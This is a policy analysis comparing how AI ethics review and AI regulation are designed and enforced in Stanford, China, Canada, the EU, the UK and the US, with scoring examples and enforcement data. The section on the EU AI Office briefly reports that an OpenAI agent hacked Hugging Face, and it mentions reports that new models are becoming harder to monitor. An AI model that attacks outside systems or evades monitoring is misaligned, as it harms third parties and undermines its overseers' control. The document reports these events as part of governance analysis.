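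The Stanford panel considers harms that an ordinary ethics committee may leave out, because such a committee usually concentrates on the people who take part in a study. A committee might see little wrong with a project that trains software on public photographs, even if the software would help a government to identify protesters. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

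Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, evaluated its first year in 2021. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. These results are encouraging, but the survey was small and measured researchers' opinions of the process, not whether their projects did less harm. A grant condition also does not bind a company that pays for its own research.

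### China's committees and their second review

China requires ethics review for some AI work, in companies as well as universities. Ten national bodies issued trial measures for all of science and technology in the Ministry of Science and Technology's notice *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), and these came into force on 1 December 2023. They cover research on people and animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Chinese committees, like Stanford's panel, are therefore supposed to consider risks to society.

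The first level of review takes place inside each organisation. A company, university or hospital that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in science, ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. An organisation without a competent committee must commission another committee to do the review. Decisions need the support of two thirds of the members present and should normally take no more than 30 days. The committee can refuse a project, or suspend or end one it has already approved.

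A central list determines which projects also need a second review. It has seven entries, including some kinds of research on human embryos and clinical studies of brain implants. Three entries concern AI and related systems:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, apps and other systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
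- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

If a Chinese hospital develops software that adjusts patients' sedation without waiting for a doctor, its own ethics committee reviews the project first. If the committee approves, the hospital applies to the provincial authorities or the relevant ministry, which convenes at least five experts from outside the committee. The experts judge whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and should report within another 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their opinion, and normally checks the project at least every six months instead of every year.

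This division of work is sensible because most projects stay with people who know the organisation, and the state saves its experts for the kinds of project it considers most dangerous. Unlike the central and local committees in the slowest European countries, the experts review the first committee's opinion as well as the project.

The weak point is that the organisation's own committee judges whether a project belongs on the central list and so needs a second review, much as New York employers judge whether the hiring law covers their tools. The organisation also pays for the committee and is the first to investigate its own breaches. However, China's measures provide for penalties if an organisation carries out a listed project without both reviews, or if committee members help it cheat. Organisations must also register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report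 on them every year.

### The 2026 measures for AI

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. The final version, still labelled a trial, is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, according to the full text in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' newsletter *清风物语* (2026). The public announcement came two weeks later. The measures provide for investigation and penalties under China's existing laws on data, cybersecurity and science, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) called them a "guideline".

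The AI measures keep the two levels and the three AI entries on the list. They require committees to examine human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and privacy. The questions committees ask on each are flexible. On fairness, for example, they ask whether the standards for choosing training data are reasonable. The procedure is much stricter, and even sets a deadline of three working days for an applicant to appeal.

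According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an English translation, the new measures require a committee in every organisation that develops AI. The requirement is probably narrower, because the new measures refer back to the 2023 measures, which require committees only where research involves sensitive areas.

Small companies may find it hard to assemble a committee of specialists. The measures let local authorities and ministries set up service centres, which review projects for other organisations and offer training and advice. The final text bars a centre from carrying out both the first and the second review of the same project, a safeguard absent from the draft translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). But the final text does not stop a centre from advising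 a company on a project and then reviewing it, which could tempt the centre to approve its own advice.

Another change weakened the measures. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a system's intended use, misuse and abuse. The final version mentions only the risks of its expected application, although it adds a duty to plan for monitoring and early warning. For a system that can imitate a person's voice, the expected application might be dubbing films, while the main danger is fraud. A committee could still ask about fraud, but the applicant no longer has an explicit duty to raise it.

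Some of the most widely used AI may also avoid the second review, which is not needed if another regulator already registers or approves the activity and checks its ethics. This can happen with generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) explains that this exemption reduces the burden on companies, and the European study shows why duplicate reviews are worth avoiding. But the exemption could weaken ethical review if the other regulator takes ethics less seriously than security or the control of content.

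The state's idea of ethics also differs from that of many researchers elsewhere. CSET's introduction describes the draft as a way to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A central authority will choose which categories count as dangerous according to its own interests, so a second review of systems that can sway the public could protect the government from criticism as well as people from manipulation.

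These official texts set out what committees should do but contain no figures on how many projects committees have refused, changed or stopped. The AI measures are too new to have much of a record. In May 2026 the ministry began a pilot programme to find practical ways of carrying out the reviews, in provinces that already host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

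The ministries should still be able to learn a lot from the reports that organisations have had to file since the 2023 measures came into force. In particular, they could count how often the second group of experts disagreed with the first committee. A rate near zero might mean that the committees were doing well or that the experts were approving everything. The ministries could find out which by sending some projects to two groups of experts, as Gale and colleagues did with their trial. But the measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, so for now outsiders cannot even count the disagreements.

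## Canada's federal departments: a central rule that each department applies to itself

Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that sets rules for how federal departments are run, requires an assessment of any automated system that helps to make decisions about people. Each department fills in the assessment itself, and its answers determine which safeguards the rule requires. Departments have to publish their assessments, whereas organisations in China only have to file similar ones with the state.

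### What the directive covers

The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It concerns administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit or let a visitor into the country, which can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers a system that contributes to such a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final choice.

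The directive can apply to systems that do not use AI. It covers a program that sorts applications by complexity, using criteria it worked out from data, and a tool that shortlists candidates for government jobs. It does not cover a program that only checks whether applicants are 18, as a regulation requires, because that program replaces nobody's judgement. Its scope is much broader than that of New York's hiring law, which an employer can avoid by giving a tool's score no more weight than an interview. But each department makes the first judgement about whether its own system is covered.

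### Turning answers into duties

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Almost two thirds of the risk points concern the data the system uses and the system's impact on people. Departments earn mitigation points for measures such as consulting the public, checking the quality of data and keeping an audit trail.

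If R is the number of risk points and M the number of mitigation points, the final score is

R / 169, if M is less than 80% of 77

0.85 × R / 169, if M is at least 80% of 77.

A score of up to 25% puts the system at level I (little or no impact), 26–50% at level II (moderate), 51–75% at level III (high) and over 75% at level IV (very high). The table lists some of the duties that the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets at each level.

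| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
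| Senior approval | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

At level II and above, the department must also have experts review the system and publish the review or a summary of it. Level II requires at least one expert and level IV at least two. The department can instead describe the system in a peer-reviewed journal.

Suppose a department builds software to assess claims for a disability benefit, and the department's assessment answers add up to 98 risk points, or 58%. To qualify for the deduction, it needs at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means 62. With 61, the score stays at 58% and the system is at level III. One more point lowers the score to 49.3% and the system to level II, where the deputy head no longer has to approve it, the staff no longer have to take courses, and the software can decide claims without a person.

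The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is not far above a boundary. A raw score of 65% would fall to about 55%, which is still level III. Rewarding mitigation is also sensible because it gives departments a reason to plan safeguards early. But the points are interchangeable, so the safeguards a department has may not replace the ones it is excused from. Protecting a claimant's data well, for example, does not reduce her hardship if the software wrongly refuses her claim. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone.

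More strangely, departments are told to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the team building the benefit software did not know the answers to questions that should have added 14 points, it would report 84 points instead of 98. The score would then be 49.7%, which would put the system at level II without any deduction. An instruction to choose the highest risk score would give the team a reason to find the answers.

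### What two published assessments leave open

The immigration department's system for sorting visitor visa applications has been through most of this process, including a peer review. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared the published documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. It cannot refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application without seeing the system's analysis.

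The department's assessment put the system at level II. It said the system would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, mainly because the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that a machine is refusing visas, but a weaker one for people whose applications aren't approved automatically, since they may wait longer. On Reddit, applicants compared waits of up to 400 days. One pregnant woman, whose family had already been refused visas once, wanted her parents with her when she gave birth but was afraid to apply again in case another refusal counted against them.

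These posts cannot show how much of the waiting the software caused. Only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts that Das and colleagues collected were in groups specifically about visitor visas, and people with a smooth application have less reason to post. The published assessment cannot show this either, because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, and many of the documents it refers to, such as those on bias tests, are not public.

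The peer review provided some scrutiny. The National Research Council, the government's research agency, praised the model's simplicity and recommended trying more complex ones. The immigration department kept the simpler kind, a decision tree, because it was easier to explain. An outsider can follow that exchange and take a side. However, the council mostly examined how the department had built the model. It did not rule on whether "little to no impact" was the right answer, although such answers determine the system's level.

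The visa system at least reached the level where a review is compulsory. Another published assessment covers an employment insurance tool that looks for claims that recalculation would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the tool 30 risk points under an older version of the questionnaire. That put it at level I, which required neither a peer review nor a notice to the public. According to the assessment, officers will do the recalculation if a claimant asks about their file. But a claimant who has received no notice may not know there is anything to ask about.

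### Counting the missing assessments

On 28 November 2025 the government published its first register of AI in federal departments, which lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries and notes that few had a completed assessment. It also cites an independent register compiled at Western University in Ontario, in which only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a public government assessment.

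Many automated tools do not need an assessment, so that 4% is not a compliance rate. The directive applies only to systems in use, including pilots that affect real people, and 44% of the systems in the government's register were still in development. It also excludes systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 and have not significantly changed since, and some federal AI dates back to 1994. Nor does it cover tools that make no administrative decisions, such as a translation tool or a chatbot that answers staff questions about travel expenses.

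The directive covers about 97 departments, but some institutions are outside it, including the Canada Revenue Agency, whose system for detecting fraudulent transactions appears in the register. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat urges departments in its scope guide to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

The directive can cover tools that only government employees use. For example, it covers a program that summarises an applicant's file for the immigration officer who decides the case, even though the applicant never sees the program. So although about 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, that does not explain the gap.

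The two lists can also miss the same system for different reasons. The immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can process them faster. Lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals. *Bureaucratic Silences* found no entry for Chinook in the register. The department maintains that the tool is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI, which would explain its absence. That argument would not exempt Chinook from an assessment, because the directive is not limited to AI, but the tool might be exempt because of its age.

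A fairer comparison would include only the 39% of registered systems that were in use, about 160. If a quarter of these helped to make administrative decisions and none was exempt, 40 would need assessments, and the 12 or so tools with assessments in the Western register would be 30% of that number. If three quarters did, 120 would need assessments and the share would fall to 10%. The true rate could be outside this range, particularly because different people compiled the two registers and departments may have published more assessments since the Western count. Readers can therefore learn little about compliance from the public totals.

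The government says the register is meant to build public trust and help departments avoid building the same thing twice. It calls this first version a "minimum viable product", compiled from existing sources including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, according to a description on the OECD's website. Such a list is useful but unlikely to include systems that nobody had documented. The government promised public consultations in 2026 on improving the register. The most useful addition would be a column in which each department said whether the directive applied to a system, with a link to the assessment or the reason there was none.

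### Attempts to verify compliance

Until recently the centre had little formal responsibility for checking departments' work. The 2023 directive made Canada's chief information officer, who works in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, responsible for guidance, maintaining the questionnaire and coordinating with others, but not for monitoring compliance. In its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which led to the 2023 text, the Secretariat planned to assess compliance with the transparency rules through its regular evaluations of how well departments are managed. These evaluations could show whether a department had published an assessment, but an evaluator would need to know the automated system to judge whether the answers were right.

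The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) then proposed changes to "increase and verify" compliance. The assistant deputy minister in charge of a system would approve its assessment. Before the system went into use, the same official would also approve a summary of how it was fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat, which would publish an annual overview. Peer reviewers would have to examine the assessment as well as the system, a requirement that would have addressed the gap in the visa review. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and when staff overrode the software.

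Other proposals would have extended the directive to the Auditor General and other officers of Parliament, and removed the duty to release the government's own source code. The Secretariat justified removing this duty by saying that no other federal source code had to be public. Dropping the duty makes the rules more consistent, but it takes away one of the few ways an outsider could test a department's description of its system.

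The Secretariat seems to have adopted at least some of these ideas. Its June 2025 guide no longer lists the officers of Parliament as exempt. By May 2026, its page on the questionnaire required departments to approve their assessments, referred to a second reporting duty with the same number as the proposed summary, and gave the chief information officer's staff the job of overseeing compliance.

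A named official is an improvement, since a parliamentary committee then knows whom to call. But the assistant deputy minister who would certify that the system was fair is usually also responsible for the programme that uses it, and so has an interest in starting it soon if the programme has a backlog. Dessein's model of the manager and the biased subordinate applies here too, because the Secretariat should expect some summaries to be somewhat too favourable but cannot tell which ones.

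A department that wants to be excused from a requirement must send its reasons to a central body, the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, after the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved them. This is a stronger check than a report after the fact, but it does not apply when a department decides that its system is outside the directive. If that decision is wrong, the department avoids every requirement, and the centre may never find out.

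### The American version

US federal agencies have more freedom to exempt themselves from the rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange human oversight. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

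Each US agency's chief AI officer grants its waivers. The officer has to decide in writing that following a required practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would seriously obstruct the agency's essential work. The agency reports waivers to OMB after granting them, whereas a Canadian department has to ask before making an exception.

The American arrangement is quicker, and someone inside an agency may well understand better than OMB why a test would be dangerous or impossible. But the chief AI officer is also supposed to promote the agency's use of AI, so the post has an inherent conflict of interest. The American rule is stricter than the Canadian one, though, in that it covers systems already in use.

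The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies more discretion than Canada's rule does. An American agency that sorted visa applications as Canada does could argue that the officer's judgement, not the software, was the principal basis for each decision. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, which limits such arguments, but an agency can still conclude that a particular system does not meet the definition.

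This makes the number of waivers hard to interpret. An agency with 20 high-impact systems and five waivers may be more candid than one that has 20 similar systems, classifies only two as high-impact and issues no waivers. OMB would need to know about the other 18 systems to compare the two agencies fairly.

### Explaining to a centre that cannot check

The requirement to comply with a rule or explain why not is familiar from company law. In Britain, listed companies can depart from the corporate governance code if they give their reasons, and shareholders who find the reasons unconvincing can vote against the directors or sell their shares. A visa applicant, by contrast, cannot take her application to another immigration department, so she depends on the centre, or on someone else with power over the department, to judge the explanation.

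On paper, Canada's central government has what it needs to hold departments to account. If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. Departments must be ready to supply documents that support their answers. If they buy a system from a company, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

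The Treasury Board can only use these powers if it has some reason to doubt an explanation, and at present most of its information comes from the departments. A federal official told Global News that there was now "a handful of projects in every department", or at least in all the medium and larger ones. Checking them all would be expensive, but the Board could check a random sample. In the Gujarat experiment, repeat tests of a random 20% of readings were part of a system that made auditors far more honest. A 20% sample of the dozen or so assessments in the Western count would be two or three.

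The Secretariat could give a second team the documents behind each of those assessments, have the team fill in the questionnaire without seeing the department's answers, and publish both scores. It could also pick some systems from the register that have no assessment and ask the departments to explain why in writing. Departments would not know which systems it would choose, so they would have to take more care with all of them.

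Some scores would differ even if everyone answered honestly, because people can disagree about whether a delayed visa has a moderate or a high impact. The British ethics committees disagreed about a single trial after reading the same application. A gap of a few points would therefore not prove that a department had understated a system's impact. But if second teams regularly put systems at a higher level than the departments did, the Treasury Board would have evidence of bias. If the scores differed in both directions, the cause would probably be vague questions, which the Secretariat would have to rewrite before it could fairly blame a department for its answers.

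## Central or local law: the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom

Canada's Treasury Board deals with departments of its own government, while the European Union and the US Congress have to deal with other governments, which have their own legislatures, courts and voters. The EU, the US and the UK have divided the work of writing, interpreting and enforcing AI rules in different ways.

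| Job | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | EU institutions, in one AI Act | Mostly the states, while Congress debates a national law | Parliament, mostly in older laws that do not mention AI, plus five government principles |
| Interpreting them | The Commission, standards bodies and national authorities | State officials and courts | Each regulator, for its own sector |
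| Enforcing them | The EU's AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other AI | Mostly state attorneys general | Each regulator, with its existing powers |

### One act and many authorities

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

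The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. For most other AI, each member state must name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test some systems before sale. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that a market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. The authority must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to think that a system breaks the Act.

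States can organise this as they like, and their choices vary widely, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland divided the work among existing bodies, including its energy, transport and medicines agencies, and Ireland named 15. A single authority can build up a team of AI specialists, while a medicines agency already knows how a hospital works. The Act requires all of them to be independent and impartial, which may be difficult in Hungary, where the authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development.

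The deadline for naming authorities was 2 August 2025. According to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Germany was among those that missed it. In mid-September, Euronews (2025) found that only seven of the 27 states had set up a single point of contact, the office that deals with the public and with other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight in March 2026.

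According to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had named both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and six had named neither. Germany's Federal Network Agency took up its role on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, which probably brings the number of states with both to ten.

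The Commission's list of contact points in the spring of 2026 was blank for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although the Future of Life Institute counts all four among the nine. Someone in Copenhagen who wanted to complain about a hiring tool would have found no address there. The Commission can take a state to court for failing to appoint an authority, but this is a slow way to get one working.

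Late appointments matter more than they might under a looser law because the AI Act leaves member states little else to decide. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He concludes that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do.

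### The Irish bottleneck in data protection

The EU has already combined central rules with national enforcement in its data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU base. For Meta, Google and several other large American technology companies, that country is Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for services used across Europe.

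The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot agree with the lead authority, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute.

In December 2018 the Irish commission opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft with a proposed fine of €30–50 million. Several of them objected, and the board ordered Ireland to reconsider. In September 2021, 33 months after opening the inquiry, the commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

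The board corrected the amount but could do nothing about the first two years, because it had no draft to review. The main weakness of a lead authority is that other countries cannot easily do anything about its delays, even though they can overrule its decisions. One case is not enough to tell whether Ireland was too lenient or the others too harsh, and a small country's regulator would have struggled to oversee that many large companies however determined it was. The EU has since adopted procedural rules for cross-border cases, which normally give the lead authority 15 months to investigate.

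### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act avoids relying on Ireland by having the AI Office supervise the largest developers' models. In July 2026 the European Union expanded the office's role with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation makes the office the only supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. The office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, courts, and products such as medical devices.

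Three hiring tools show how this works:

| Hiring tool | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the tool's maker |
|---|---|---|
| A large AI company builds it on its own general-purpose model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A small vendor builds it on the large company's model | AI Office | National authority |
| A small vendor builds it from a simple ranking program | No separate supervisor | National authority |

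A bank that buys any of these tools answers to its national authority for how it uses them. The first two tools could do the same job equally well and still have different supervisors, because the supervisor depends on who made the tool rather than how much harm it could do. The advantage is that officials who already know a model also examine the products its developer builds on it.

The drafters seem to have learned from data protection. A national authority with good reason to suspect a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, saying whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. This rule doesn't limit how long an investigation can take, but it does prevent a silent delay of two years.

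The office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to give it access to a system. It can impose fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For the companies it supervises, it also takes charge of the independent tests that some high-risk systems need before sale. The Commission assigns these tests to approved testing bodies, but the company still pays those bodies directly. Under the remedy that worked in Gujarat, factories could neither choose their auditors nor pay them directly, so the EU has adopted only the first half of it.

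The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment, they now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later. The regulation attributes the delay to the technical standards that explain how to comply, which were late, and to national authorities, which were late in being set up. States that had not acted therefore helped delay protection even in states that were ready.

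A further exemption worsens the effects of the delay. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor could put a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Most vendors may soon lose the exemption because software changes often, but it rewards those that leave an old system unchanged.

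Other changes both loosened and tightened the rules. Companies now only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough. The EU also added a ban on AI systems made to generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and on systems that foreseeably do so because they lack reasonable safeguards.

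The Omnibus kept a rule that New York could usefully copy in its hiring law. A provider whose system falls under a high-risk heading can avoid the duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. But the provider must write down its reasons before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database, and authorities can demand to see the reasons.

### Thirty-six evaluators in Brussels

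The Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

That is enough people for a fair number of assessments. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, so 36 people could do about 60 of that size in a year if they did nothing else. But they will have other duties, and Anthropic had invited METR in. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's normal budget process, so the money is not guaranteed. But it lets the office recover the cost of its work from companies that break the rules.

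The Commission started in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

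If the answers are poor, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers want the Commission first to evaluate the models itself, and ultimately to impose fines and remove models from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare, such as how much computing power they used. Like Canada's Treasury Board, the AI Office therefore has strong formal powers but gets most of its information from the organisations it supervises. However, the AI Office's evaluators can test a model, whereas nobody at the Treasury Board is required to inspect a department's software.

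### Preemption as a floor and as a ceiling

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own. Congress could displace these laws through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Preemption can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or bar states from adding stricter rules (a ceiling).

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. If the law were a floor, a state could still require reports within three days, just as many states set a minimum wage above the federal one. If it were a ceiling, the state's three-day rule would be void, and developers would have 15 days everywhere.

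The floor did well in the earlier numerical example because every organisation erred by doing too little. People who want a ceiling think that some states err by demanding too much, which a floor does not prevent.

A serious argument for a single national law is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in California affects people in Texas, who cannot vote there. Oates's theorem assumes that there are no such spillovers. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for the protection of consumers and children, and could decide how to use AI in their own police forces and schools.

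However, harm also crosses state borders. A model that helps someone attack a power grid can affect a state that has no AI law. Spillovers are therefore a good reason for Congress to regulate developers, but a poor one for stopping the states from regulating them while Congress does nothing.

### Eighteen months of attempts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The bill contained no comparable federal protections. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

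President Trump then wanted the annual defence bill to block state AI laws, but Republicans left the block out. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it "controversial" and thought both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The report also describes a $150 million lobbying battle over the issue.

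In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or the state changed or repealed them.

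The next attempt to override state AI laws included federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would leave in place their laws on how people use AI. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements.

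A document from Trahan's office listed state laws that the bill would preempt, including a Californian law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models would be "federalized", although the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards, so the US would have central rules and local enforcement, similar to Europe.

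Safety groups objected to the draft. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but did not want Congress to pass it as written. It preferred narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

By September, Senators Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that went further than the House draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in a federal court. METR and OpenAI's assessors have no such power to block releases. The bill would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays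 these terms from Reuters, which relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks because the senators had published no text.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The new Congress wants much more regulation than the old one, but Trump can veto its bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto creates an opening for light regulation. It could equally produce no law at all, because the president wants to limit how strict regulation can be, the majority wants to set a minimum, and each can block the other, which would leave the state laws in place until they agree.

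### Colorado and California as laboratories

Supporters of state laws often describe the states as laboratories, in which one state tries a policy and the others learn from the result. Colorado and California have tried very different policies.

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned of a patchwork of state laws and said he would prefer a national approach. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on how to rewrite it and postponed it to the end of June 2026.

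California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

Other lawmakers soon copied California's SB 53. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The House draft, a federal bill that would displace SB 53, uses California's revenue threshold and its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

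But the other lawmakers acted before California's experiment had produced results. New York signed its law before SB 53 had taken effect, and the House draft appeared five months after it did. Nobody could yet have known whether California's reports were accurate, let alone whether they were preventing accidents. These lawmakers had learned that such a bill could pass and that the companies could tolerate it, which is useful to know but is little evidence about safety.

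### Costs and gaps

The states' laws differ more than they conflict. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California normally allows 15 days, so a company that reports within 72 hours satisfies both. Two laws would conflict if one state required employers to record applicants' race to test for bias and another forbade them to collect it.

Even when state laws don't conflict, a company has to work out what each one requires, and the cost of doing so is mainly a problem for small companies. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $15,000 per state and that 20 states have relevant laws. The total of $300,000 is 0.06% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 15% for a start-up that earns $2 million.

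This weakens the case for displacing laws like SB 53, whose main duties do not apply to small companies. It is a better argument against California's law on training data, which has no such threshold, and against having many different rules for hiring tools, which small employers use. But the House draft would relieve the largest developers of laws they can easily afford to follow and leave rules on the use of AI to the states, so a small firm recruiting in 20 states would still have to check the rules in all 20.

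A single law does not guarantee low costs either. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because compliance was more burdensome than expected, even though every company faced the same text. Uncertainty about what the text required created some of the costs that a single law was meant to prevent.

Preemption can also leave gaps, because developing AI and using it are hard to separate when a product causes harm. If a hiring tool has learned from biased records, the state could still make employers check its results. It probably could not make the vendor train the tool on better data, although only the vendor can do so. An employer that finds the bias may have no remedy except to stop using the tool.

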